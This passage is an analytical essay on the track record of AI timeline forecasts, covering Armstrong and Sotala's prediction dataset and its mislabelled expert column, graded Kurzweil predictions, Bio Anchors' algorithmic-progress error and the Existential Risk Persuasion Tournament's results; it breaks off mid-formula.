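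AI Digest's survey allows a more direct test, because respondents also gave dates for machines that outperform people at everything. If short timelines came from a better understanding of AI progress, the people who held them should have forecast the benchmark results more accurately. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance, so a year of benchmark results barely favours either group. However, 90% of respondents expected these machines by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people whose dates are only a few years apart, such as 2028 and 2035. Too few expected them late in the century to show how accurate that group's forecasts would be.

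### Who was right early

Another argument is based on people's track records instead of trends. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls attending a 2015 effective altruism conference as a journalist, where many people were worried about AI. He wrote an article saying they were neglecting the world's poorest people for a technology that did not exist. He now considers this an obvious mistake. The people he met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews concludes that he should trust this community much more, including when its predictions sound wild.

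He also cites recent forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both come from that community, finished third and fourteenth among AI Digest's 421 respondents. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 in a 2024 essay that many thought extreme. Matthews puts the likely total at $650 to $700 billion.

But early believers are a selected group too. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to in 2015, and the people he names became prominent because of the rise of AI. He partly avoids this problem by trusting the community as a whole, which existed before anyone knew whether it would be right, but someone still has to choose which community to trust. Suppose twenty small groups each stake their reputation on an idea with an independent 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and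 any group that is right will look far-sighted even if all twenty were guessing. Matthews cites the predictions of one unsuccessful group, the futurists known as Extropians, as a case of speculation "going badly wrong".

Cotra's and Wildeford's results are harder to attribute to luck, because both were known for their forecasting before the survey and weren't singled out only after doing well. But they also expected much less revenue than the companies earned. Nardo thinks the wider group's advantage came mostly from taking trend lines seriously, which helps with predicting capabilities and much less with predicting politics or the economy.

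Matthews credits the community in 2015 specifically with being open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. He calls his rule of trusting it "a blunt heuristic", partly because its members disagree so much. Even after converging on 2027 for an AI that can replace human researchers, members of the *AI 2027* group gave probabilities from 35% to 65% that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

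## Whether the result depends on who selects and grades the forecasts

Sceptics and believers both rely on collections of forecasts that people chose and graded. If the result depends on who chooses the forecasts, a second person who chooses or grades differently should often reach a different verdict. We can check this for a few collections of AI forecasts because other people have re-examined the same data.

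### Experts and non-experts

The best-known collection is the database of 257 AI predictions that Armstrong and colleagues used in 2014. Two researchers from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which is concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, had compiled it from published sources. Armstrong and Sotala had already analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

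To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability. He had to use his judgement when the wording was ambiguous. "Within thirty years", for example, could be a range, which puts AI 15 years away, or an end date, which puts it 30 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts, and the two sets looked almost the same. Both were widely scattered, and 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the non-experts' put AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert in predicting when AI will arrive.

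The comparison was based on a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained. Katja Grace was using the data for AI Impacts, a research project on when human-level AI might arrive, and she noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. She worked out what had probably happened:

1. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Each stood for one possible answer, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" or "expert authority".
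2. "Expert authority" seems to have meant that the date rested on an expert's judgement without further reasons. The expert could be the forecaster or somebody the forecaster relied on.
3. Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, which matches the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. Somebody had apparently read that column as "this person is an expert".
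4. Experts who gave reasons for their dates therefore ended up among the non-experts, and non-experts who relied on experts ended up among the experts.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error. Five people, including I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had explained their dates on one occasion but not on another. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Minsky, and the non-expert group included Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher.

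Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. Ten mistakes in 95 would probably not hide a large difference between experts and everyone else, but forty could. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' work. His category of AGI researchers covers people trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.

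| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little, but they still show how much a comparison of experts with non-experts depends on who counts as an expert. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year range four times as often as the "others", while AI researchers chose it much less often than futurists. Combining AGI researchers with AI researchers, and futurists with others, would hide most of these differences.

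Later surveys avoided this problem by deciding who the experts were before asking anyone for a date. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compares estimates by AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts of when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2061 and 2065 for the two expert groups and 2039 for the non-experts. Such groups can agree closely on a question about the near future, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The median was 3.5 hours for superforecasters and three hours for the public.

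None of this shows that experts are more accurate. The original comparison couldn't have shown that they aren't, because it compared the dates people gave, not how accurate those dates were.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the mistaken finding in 2014, before anyone had noticed the problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated it nine years after Grace's post corrected it, describing expert predictions as "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". DeepMind's researchers used the finding to argue for caution about any particular timeline, but the experts' disagreement with one another is reason enough for caution.

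### Whom the collectors knew

Correcting the labels does not correct for how the predictions were selected. By 2018, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Armstrong and Sotala used 95 predictions, about 7% of that number, and these were not a random sample.

About 70% of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from three groups. The two largest had ties to MIRI, where the people who collected the forecasts worked. One was the futurists of the 1990s, who included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The other was the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and most of those interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created.

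The collectors probably affected the result without meaning to, because people search first in places they know. Futurists chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead far more often than the "others" did, so collectors with different acquaintances could have found a much lower overall share of such forecasts than 36%. Muehlhauser came across several suitable forecasts in his own reading that the collection lacked. He also found that secondary sources, which the collectors had used for much of the data, often disagreed with the originals.

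People who publish a date may also differ from colleagues who don't. Armstrong and colleagues cite one piece of evidence for this, the 1972 survey of computer scientists in which the largest group chose the latest period offered.

### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The usual explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work sound important but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found support for the twenty-year pattern, with 34 of the 95 predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead.

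However, Armstrong chose that range after seeing the data. In an early blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, he reported that the stereotype of 20 to 30 years did not quite fit, but that 15 to 25 years would. Almost any set of dates has some ten-year range that contains more predictions than the others, so finding one is weak evidence that forecasters tend to favor it. When he regrouped the predictions in 2016, the range was 10 to 25 years. This wider range contained the same share of predictions, 36%, which suggests that they were not very tightly clustered.

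The law that forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away needs to hold for forecasts that nobody had seen when it was proposed. Large surveys of AI researchers provide such forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, or 45, 38 and 24 years away. On the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Sarma and colleagues, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or from about fifty years away to about seven. Metaculus uses an easier definition of human-level AI than the surveys do, but the law fails in both places, because only the latest of the three surveys falls within the range and the Metaculus median went from well above it to well below it.

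The pattern persisted for a while within the original collection. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of that collection, forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI in about the same number of years, although six predictions from before 1980 were probably more optimistic.

AI researchers may also have a milder form of this habit, moving their predicted dates later as time passes, but by less than the time elapsed. In Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared researchers' answers in 2016 and 2022 to identical questions about 32 milestones. The predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if respondents had named the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same calendar dates. The respondents were mostly different people, so the habit, if it is one, is a pattern across the field more than in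 individual forecasters.

### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

The Maes-Garreau law is the theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed it in 2007 and named it after two people who had influenced him. If true, it would be a good reason to ignore many optimistic dates.

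Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test, based on age. Older people have fewer years left, so under the law they should expect AI much sooner than young people do. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was almost zero (−0.017). Earlier, smaller and informal analyses had supported the law. The two larger tests agree with each other although they use different methods, and neither depends on the column that caused the trouble over experts. But both use versions of the MIRI collection, so its unusual membership could be hiding the effect.

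### Kurzweil's marks

Even when everyone agrees on whose forecasts to use, someone has to decide which came true. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, contains many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could, in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

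The volunteers made 531 judgements. They marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%. Armstrong and colleagues gave Kurzweil's success rate as 42%, which includes the "weakly true" marks. Excluding the unclassified judgements raises it to 48%, and counting only the "true" marks lowers it to 27%. A second group of volunteers marked 57% false or weakly false, compared with 46% in the first group, though they did not work in random order.

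One review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%), and another gave him 127 out of 147 (86%). Differences in how reviewers divided the book into predictions may explain part of the gap between these scores and the volunteers' score, but probably not all of it. Even if Kurzweil's list of 108 left out 64 of the volunteers' 172 statements, and all 64 were false, his 102 successes would still be 59% of the total.

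The exact success rate depends heavily on the grader, but both groups of volunteers gave Kurzweil far lower marks than he gave himself. Armstrong and colleagues still thought 42% was impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. That is reasonable but hard to test without another forecaster's predictions on the same 172 statements. If other informed people in 1999 would also have got 42% right, the score would not show that Kurzweil was unusually good at forecasting.

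### Regrading the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey of AI researchers offers a better test, because its questions were fixed in advance and several people later graded the answers. Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 Alexander concluded in Asterisk that the forecasts had been "just right". The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six.

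Levermore (2023) graded the same list independently and came to a similar verdict. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine the researchers had expected. He and Alexander disagreed about only one of the 32, writing an essay that would get high marks in a high-school history class. Alexander dated that success to 2023, so they may have disagreed partly because Levermore graded so early in the year.

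Alexander's own grades were less consistent. When he graded the 2016 forecasts, he counted AI as able to transcribe accented speech as well as a person and to build a 3D model from a video, but he counted neither when he graded the 2022 forecasts in the same article. The 2016 researchers had predicted both milestones for 2026. If neither is counted, AI reached four milestones sooner than they expected and was late for six, so their forecasts look slightly too optimistic.

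Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and their score got worse when he made all their dates 1.5 times as far away or moved them closer by the same factor. This is evidence that their general pace was about right. It is weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first, because someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down may have made the researchers look a little worse than they were.

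In their Planned Obsolescence article about experts' surprise at language models, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper agree with Alexander about both the 2016 survey and Grace's 2022 survey. The two accounts seem to conflict mainly because they put different records in the headline. Cotra and Piper described the 2016 forecasts as "reasonably well-calibrated", and the surprise they reported came from other records. In a 2021 contest, for example, superforecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later, and it scored 50%. The forecasts in Grace's 2022 survey also did badly. Alexander found nine milestones that AI reached sooner than those respondents expected, three of them before the survey began, and none that it reached later.

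Both the Planned Obsolescence writers and Levermore noticed that the "just right" average combined two opposite errors. AI had improved faster than the 2016 researchers expected at language and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. The same researchers would have looked too cautious if Grace had asked more questions about language, or too optimistic if she had asked more about robots. She wrote the list before anyone knew the answers, so she could not have rigged the result, but the balance between the two errors was partly luck. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the verdict on AI Digest's survey about 2025 also differs between benchmarks, revenue and public concern.

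The result also depends on when the forecasts are graded. In 2016 the researchers' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066. That forecast was still open in 2023, so it could not count as an error then. By Alexander's wording of the milestone, the proofs of 2026 met it forty years early. Levermore labels the milestone "Prove and generate top theorems", and a grader who also required AI to come up with the theorem might not consider it met.

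### Which findings hold up

The finding about experts and non-experts failed when someone checked the labels, and the 15-to-25-year law failed on forecasts from outside the collection that inspired it. Verdicts that a group was too optimistic, too cautious or just right could also easily change, because they average over the questions someone chose to ask and depend on what had happened by the day of grading. Both sides in the present dispute rely on such verdicts, including the believers who cite Todd's scores.

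More specific findings depend less on who selects and grades the forecasts. Two graders independently found that language had outpaced robotics, and no outside assessor's grade for Kurzweil's forecasts came close to the one he gave himself. Experts also disagree widely about AI in groups that MIRI did not help choose. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or higher, while another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

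Many headline verdicts therefore do depend on who selects and grades the forecasts, but other people can sometimes correct them. Grace could find the error in the 2012 paper because Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet.

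## What a missed date says about the theory behind it

A missed date, like the unbroken thread in Lakatos's example, shows that either the theory or one of its auxiliary assumptions was false, but not which one.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised it for physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it "holist underdetermination", because nobody can test one hypothesis in isolation.

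Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning single tests that decide between two theories. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. Light was slower in water, as the wave theory implied, and many physicists took this as proof that light was not made of particles. But Foucault saw only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. To conclude anything about particles from the spots, he needed assumptions about his apparatus and about how particles would behave in water. Physicists now think that light does come in particles, though not of the kind Foucault's opponents had in mind.

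Quine claimed that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may" by changing enough other beliefs. Laudan objected in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that a way of saving a theory can be logically possible without being reasonable. When a forecast misses its date, we still have to decide how much of the error to attribute to the theory behind it.

### Dreyfus and the stalled programs of the 1960s

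The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus put nearly all the blame for missed forecasts on the theory behind them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he reviewed AI research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in almost every area. One much-praised chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and programs still couldn't choose the right word from its context.

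Dreyfus wanted to refute the doctrine that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps, like those of a computer program applying rules to symbols. He thought people also do something different. A chess player first notices that a rook looks weak, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board, and only then works through the possible moves one at a time. The programs of the day could only work through the moves.

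Dreyfus saw that researchers could blame the failures on something other than the doctrine, but he argued that they needed independent grounds for thinking that the mind works in such steps, and that they had none. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had compared their General Problem Solver, step by step, with a person thinking aloud about the same logic problem, and found five discrepancies. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and the program did nothing equivalent. Newell and Simon suggested giving the program some hindsight. Dreyfus compared them to ancient astronomers who saved a bad theory by adding epicycles. Newell and Simon also cited a growing body of evidence that brains and computers use similar elementary processes, but as far as Dreyfus could tell, this evidence consisted of the programs themselves.

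Dreyfus's demand for independent grounds was fair, but he didn't apply it strictly enough to his own conclusion. The programs might have failed because the computers were too slow, or because nobody had yet found the right rules. He admitted that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would get, yet he called the recent work a "crucial experiment" that disconfirmed the doctrine. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe none could. With the computers of 1965, progress would probably have stalled whether or not the doctrine was true, so the stall was only modest evidence against it.

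Dreyfus was probably right about how people play chess, but the inference went wrong because a computer did not have to play as people do. The one that beat the world champion in 1997 relied heavily on examining some 200 million positions a second.

Later reviewers have still judged Dreyfus favorably. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and with understanding why computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. They find this more impressive because he had no apparent background in AI. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the paper he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

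In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus used Lakatos's term "degenerating research programme" to describe rule-based AI. That judgment has held up well, since today's leading systems mostly came from a different tradition.

His broader claims have not held up. In 1965 he sorted intelligent activities into four classes. For the class that included translating natural languages, solving riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns, he listed the suitable kinds of program as "None". He argued that machines able to do such things could not be digital computers. Neural networks now do all of them on digital chips.

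Muehlhauser takes "digital computer" in Dreyfus's paper to mean a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the time, in which case much of the claim would still hold. Armstrong and colleagues think the paper strongly suggests a limit on AI progress itself. Each reading has some support. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. He didn't foresee that a network could learn from examples without anyone knowing those equations. His forecast failed largely because of an auxiliary assumption, that people would have to supply a digital computer with explicit facts and rules, so his view of human thought may still be right.

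### Neural networks and Feyerabend's objection

Rule-based AI had a rival from the start. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two early schools. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics, took learning as its model, and tried to simulate how neurons interact.

The second school's best-known design was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what such networks could not do.

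One of the limits is that a perceptron can't be trained to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *u* and *v* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so *u* and *v* must each be greater than *t*. But then *u* + *v* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron fires when both inputs are on.

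According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. Anyone applying Lakatos's standards in the 1970s would probably have called the research programme degenerating.

The proof above is sound, but it applies only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding another layer between input and output solves the problem. So the proof refuted an auxiliary assumption, that one layer would be enough, but not the core idea that networks of simple units can learn to behave intelligently. Minsky and Papert knew that people could add layers, but suspected that more layers wouldn't help much. A good way to train the extra layers became widely known only in 1986, and researchers also lacked computing power. In 1963, Claude Shannon pointed out that simulated networks contained a few thousand neurons at best, while he believed the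 brain had ten billion. In 2012, 43 years after Minsky and Papert's book, a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks have dominated AI since.

Paul Feyerabend had already described the difficulty that such a comeback poses for Lakatos. In a 1970 essay, he argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. Yet any limit would be arbitrary. If scientists may wait ten years, it is hard to say why they shouldn't wait eleven. A fixed limit would also make scientists give up good theories too early, which is the fault Lakatos had found in Popper's rule. A fifteen-year limit starting in 1969 would have ended work on neural networks in 1984, shortly before their first revival, and even a forty-year limit would have ended it in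 2009. A limit of several centuries would have allowed that work to continue, but also the work of the alchemists to whom Dreyfus compared AI researchers.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. He meant his standards to show how well a programme had done so far, and scientists could decide for themselves whether to continue with it. But he accepted that journal editors could refuse papers that only explained away failures, and that research foundations could deny funding.

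The distinction between appraisal and advice answers Feyerabend's objection only as it applies to appraisal. A series of missed dates can lower a doctrine's standing without setting a year by which everyone must abandon it. Lakatos's advice to funders is harder to defend, because the foundations and agencies that gave up on neural networks after 1969 did roughly what he recommended and may have delayed the field by years. But this one case can't show how often a poor record is misleading, because people remember neural networks for their comeback and hardly anyone writes about the programmes that funders were right to drop.

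### Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled this up to the whole brain, arriving at 10 trillion operations a second. From the trend in computing power, he expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Computers had reached the speed by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

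Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this way of forecasting "the trick that never works". The essay is an invented dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and later forecasters. In his view, the arrival date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available;
- how much people have learned about algorithms and the mind;
- how much computing power an AI would need, given what people have learned.

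Of the three, only computing power can be read off a graph. Yudkowsky thought forecasters knew almost nothing about the other two, and that not knowing either one was enough to make the predicted date unreliable. He would have made the same criticism of Moravec's method even if human-level AI had arrived in 2010, since he was not arguing that such dates are always too early.

Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several estimates of the computation needed to train it, most of them based on the brain or on evolution, and combined them in a weighted average. She then estimated when developers could afford that much. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives her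 results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters had long tended to put AI about thirty years away, and that Cotra's elaborate model had given almost exactly the same answer.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better at setting a rough limit than at naming a date. By the time developers can afford to train an AI by brute force, he argued, someone will probably have built one by that route or a cheaper one. This argument holds whichever method wins, provided that brute force can work at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop producing large gains not far above GPT-3's level.

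Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast for 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky expected transformative AI in about 2060, and by that standard the forecast looked far better than the common view that AI was nowhere near. This defence is weaker, because Karnofsky was judging Moravec's forecast against his own rather than against an outcome. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken 42 years from Moravec's book, nearly twice the 22 years to his earliest date.

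### Which of Cotra's assumptions failed

Cotra gave a separate figure for each assumption in her model, so *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) could be more specific about it than anyone can be about Moravec's. Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her figures, and those in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, with data from Epoch AI. Each number in the table is a yearly multiple. The 2.8 is not in Alexander's review but follows from the other two figures in its column.

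| What grows | Assumed in the models | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| The two combined ("effective compute") | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from her forecast of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every sixteen months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by the time of the study matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to the same weakness at the time,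 though only as an aside.

A simplified version of the model shows why this one number mattered so much. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase in effective compute. At a constant rate of growth,

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly multiple)

With a multiple of 3.6 this takes about 22 years from 2020, and with 10.7 it takes about 12. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. An error in the amount of computation required moves the date much less. If Cotra's estimate of that amount was ten times too low, the date moves by less than two years at her assumed rate of growth. So the strangest part of her report, the comparisons with brains and evolution, mattered less than a growth rate she had given little attention.

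Cotra's median date is still 26 years away, so nobody can yet show that it is wrong, but an input to her model has turned out to be wrong. Alexander considers her date implausible because of that input and because most forecasters now expect AI sooner. Only the first reason is independent of other people's forecasts.

Yudkowsky's essay looks half right. Cotra's model went wrong on progress in algorithms, one of the two things he said forecasters didn't know. He also thought her dates were too late, which now seems likely. But Epoch AI has since been able to estimate the rate of that progress, and Alexander finds that AI has mostly kept improving in step with effective compute, without the change of method that Yudkowsky expected. Cotra's highest and lowest estimates of the computation required roughly cancel out, and Alexander can't tell whether her estimates were skilful or lucky.

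### How much a miss should count

These cases suggest, as a working rule, that a missed date counts against a theory to the extent that the theory fixed the date firmly and people had independently checked the other assumptions.

The rule follows from the likelihood ratio. Let *a* be the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions are true. Let *f* be the probability that the event happens by the date if the doctrine and those assumptions are all true. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the event can't happen by then in any other way. A miss is then certain if the doctrine is false, and

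probability of a miss if the doctrine is true = 1 − *f* × *a*

Newton's laws and good observations fixed the return of Halley's comet quite firmly. If *f* was 1 and *a* was 0.95, a failure to return would have counted twenty to one against Newton. Moravec's forecast was much looser. His assumption about computing power held, but suppose there was only a 30% chance that his figure for the brain was right, and a 30% chance that researchers would know by 2010 how to program such a machine. Then *a* is 0.09 and the miss has a probability of 0.91 under his doctrine, so it barely counts against the doctrine even if *f* is 1. Someone who holds that only computing power matters can't blame the miss on ignorance about programming. For them *a* is 0.3 and the miss has a probability of 0.7, so it counts more against their doctrine.

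If nobody could check a theory's assumptions independently, its supporters could excuse any missed date by blaming one of them. Newell and Simon's only evidence for their missing mechanism was the discrepancy it was meant to explain. Epoch AI's growth figures are a better kind of correction because researchers can check them against records of chips and training runs without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

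They also make the corrected forecast easier to test. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year and transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2033, supporters of the brain-based method can say that they underestimated the computation required by a factor of about a thousand. If it still hasn't arrived by 2040, they will have to say that the factor was more than ten billion.

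## Whether accuracy about near events carries over to distant ones

Nobody can check until 2100 whether AI has caused human extinction by then, and even humanity's survival would barely show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate of the risk, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten.

To decide whose distant forecasts to trust, people look at how the same forecasters did on nearer events. Believers do this when they cite recent underestimates of AI progress, and sceptics do it when they cite Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The method works only if people who are right about the next few years also tend to be right about the following decades.

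### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to test whether accuracy about near events carries over to distant ones. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and other subjects related to global disasters. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about dates as late as 2100. They worked in teams and explained their reasoning, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

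By the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The two groups disagreed most about extinction caused by AI, for which the medians were 3% for experts on the subject and 0.38% for superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

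### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column shows the likelihood ratio.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
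|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

For the three test scores, these are presumably the probabilities that AI would score at least as high as it did, since any exact score is very unlikely.

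The argument from past failures may have contributed to the superforecasters' low estimates. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more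 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Someone who had seen only the AI results might have concluded that experts are better forecasters in general.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

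However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This limits what a good score can show, because a forecaster who always says that nothing dramatic will happen does well over three years, whether or not a catastrophe is likely later in the century.

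### Four AI results and one cause

If someone treats the two groups as rival views and multiplies the four ratios in the table, the product is about 65. Starting from even odds, they would end up more than 98% confident in the experts' view.

But the four results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and that one development raised the scores on all three tests and produced the systems that reached gold. A superforecaster who gave the MMLU result a 7% chance in 2022 would have given it a much higher chance after learning how well AI had done on MATH. The MMLU result therefore added much less evidence than its ratio of 3.5 suggests.

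If *ρ* is the correlation between the results under either view, a rough correction is

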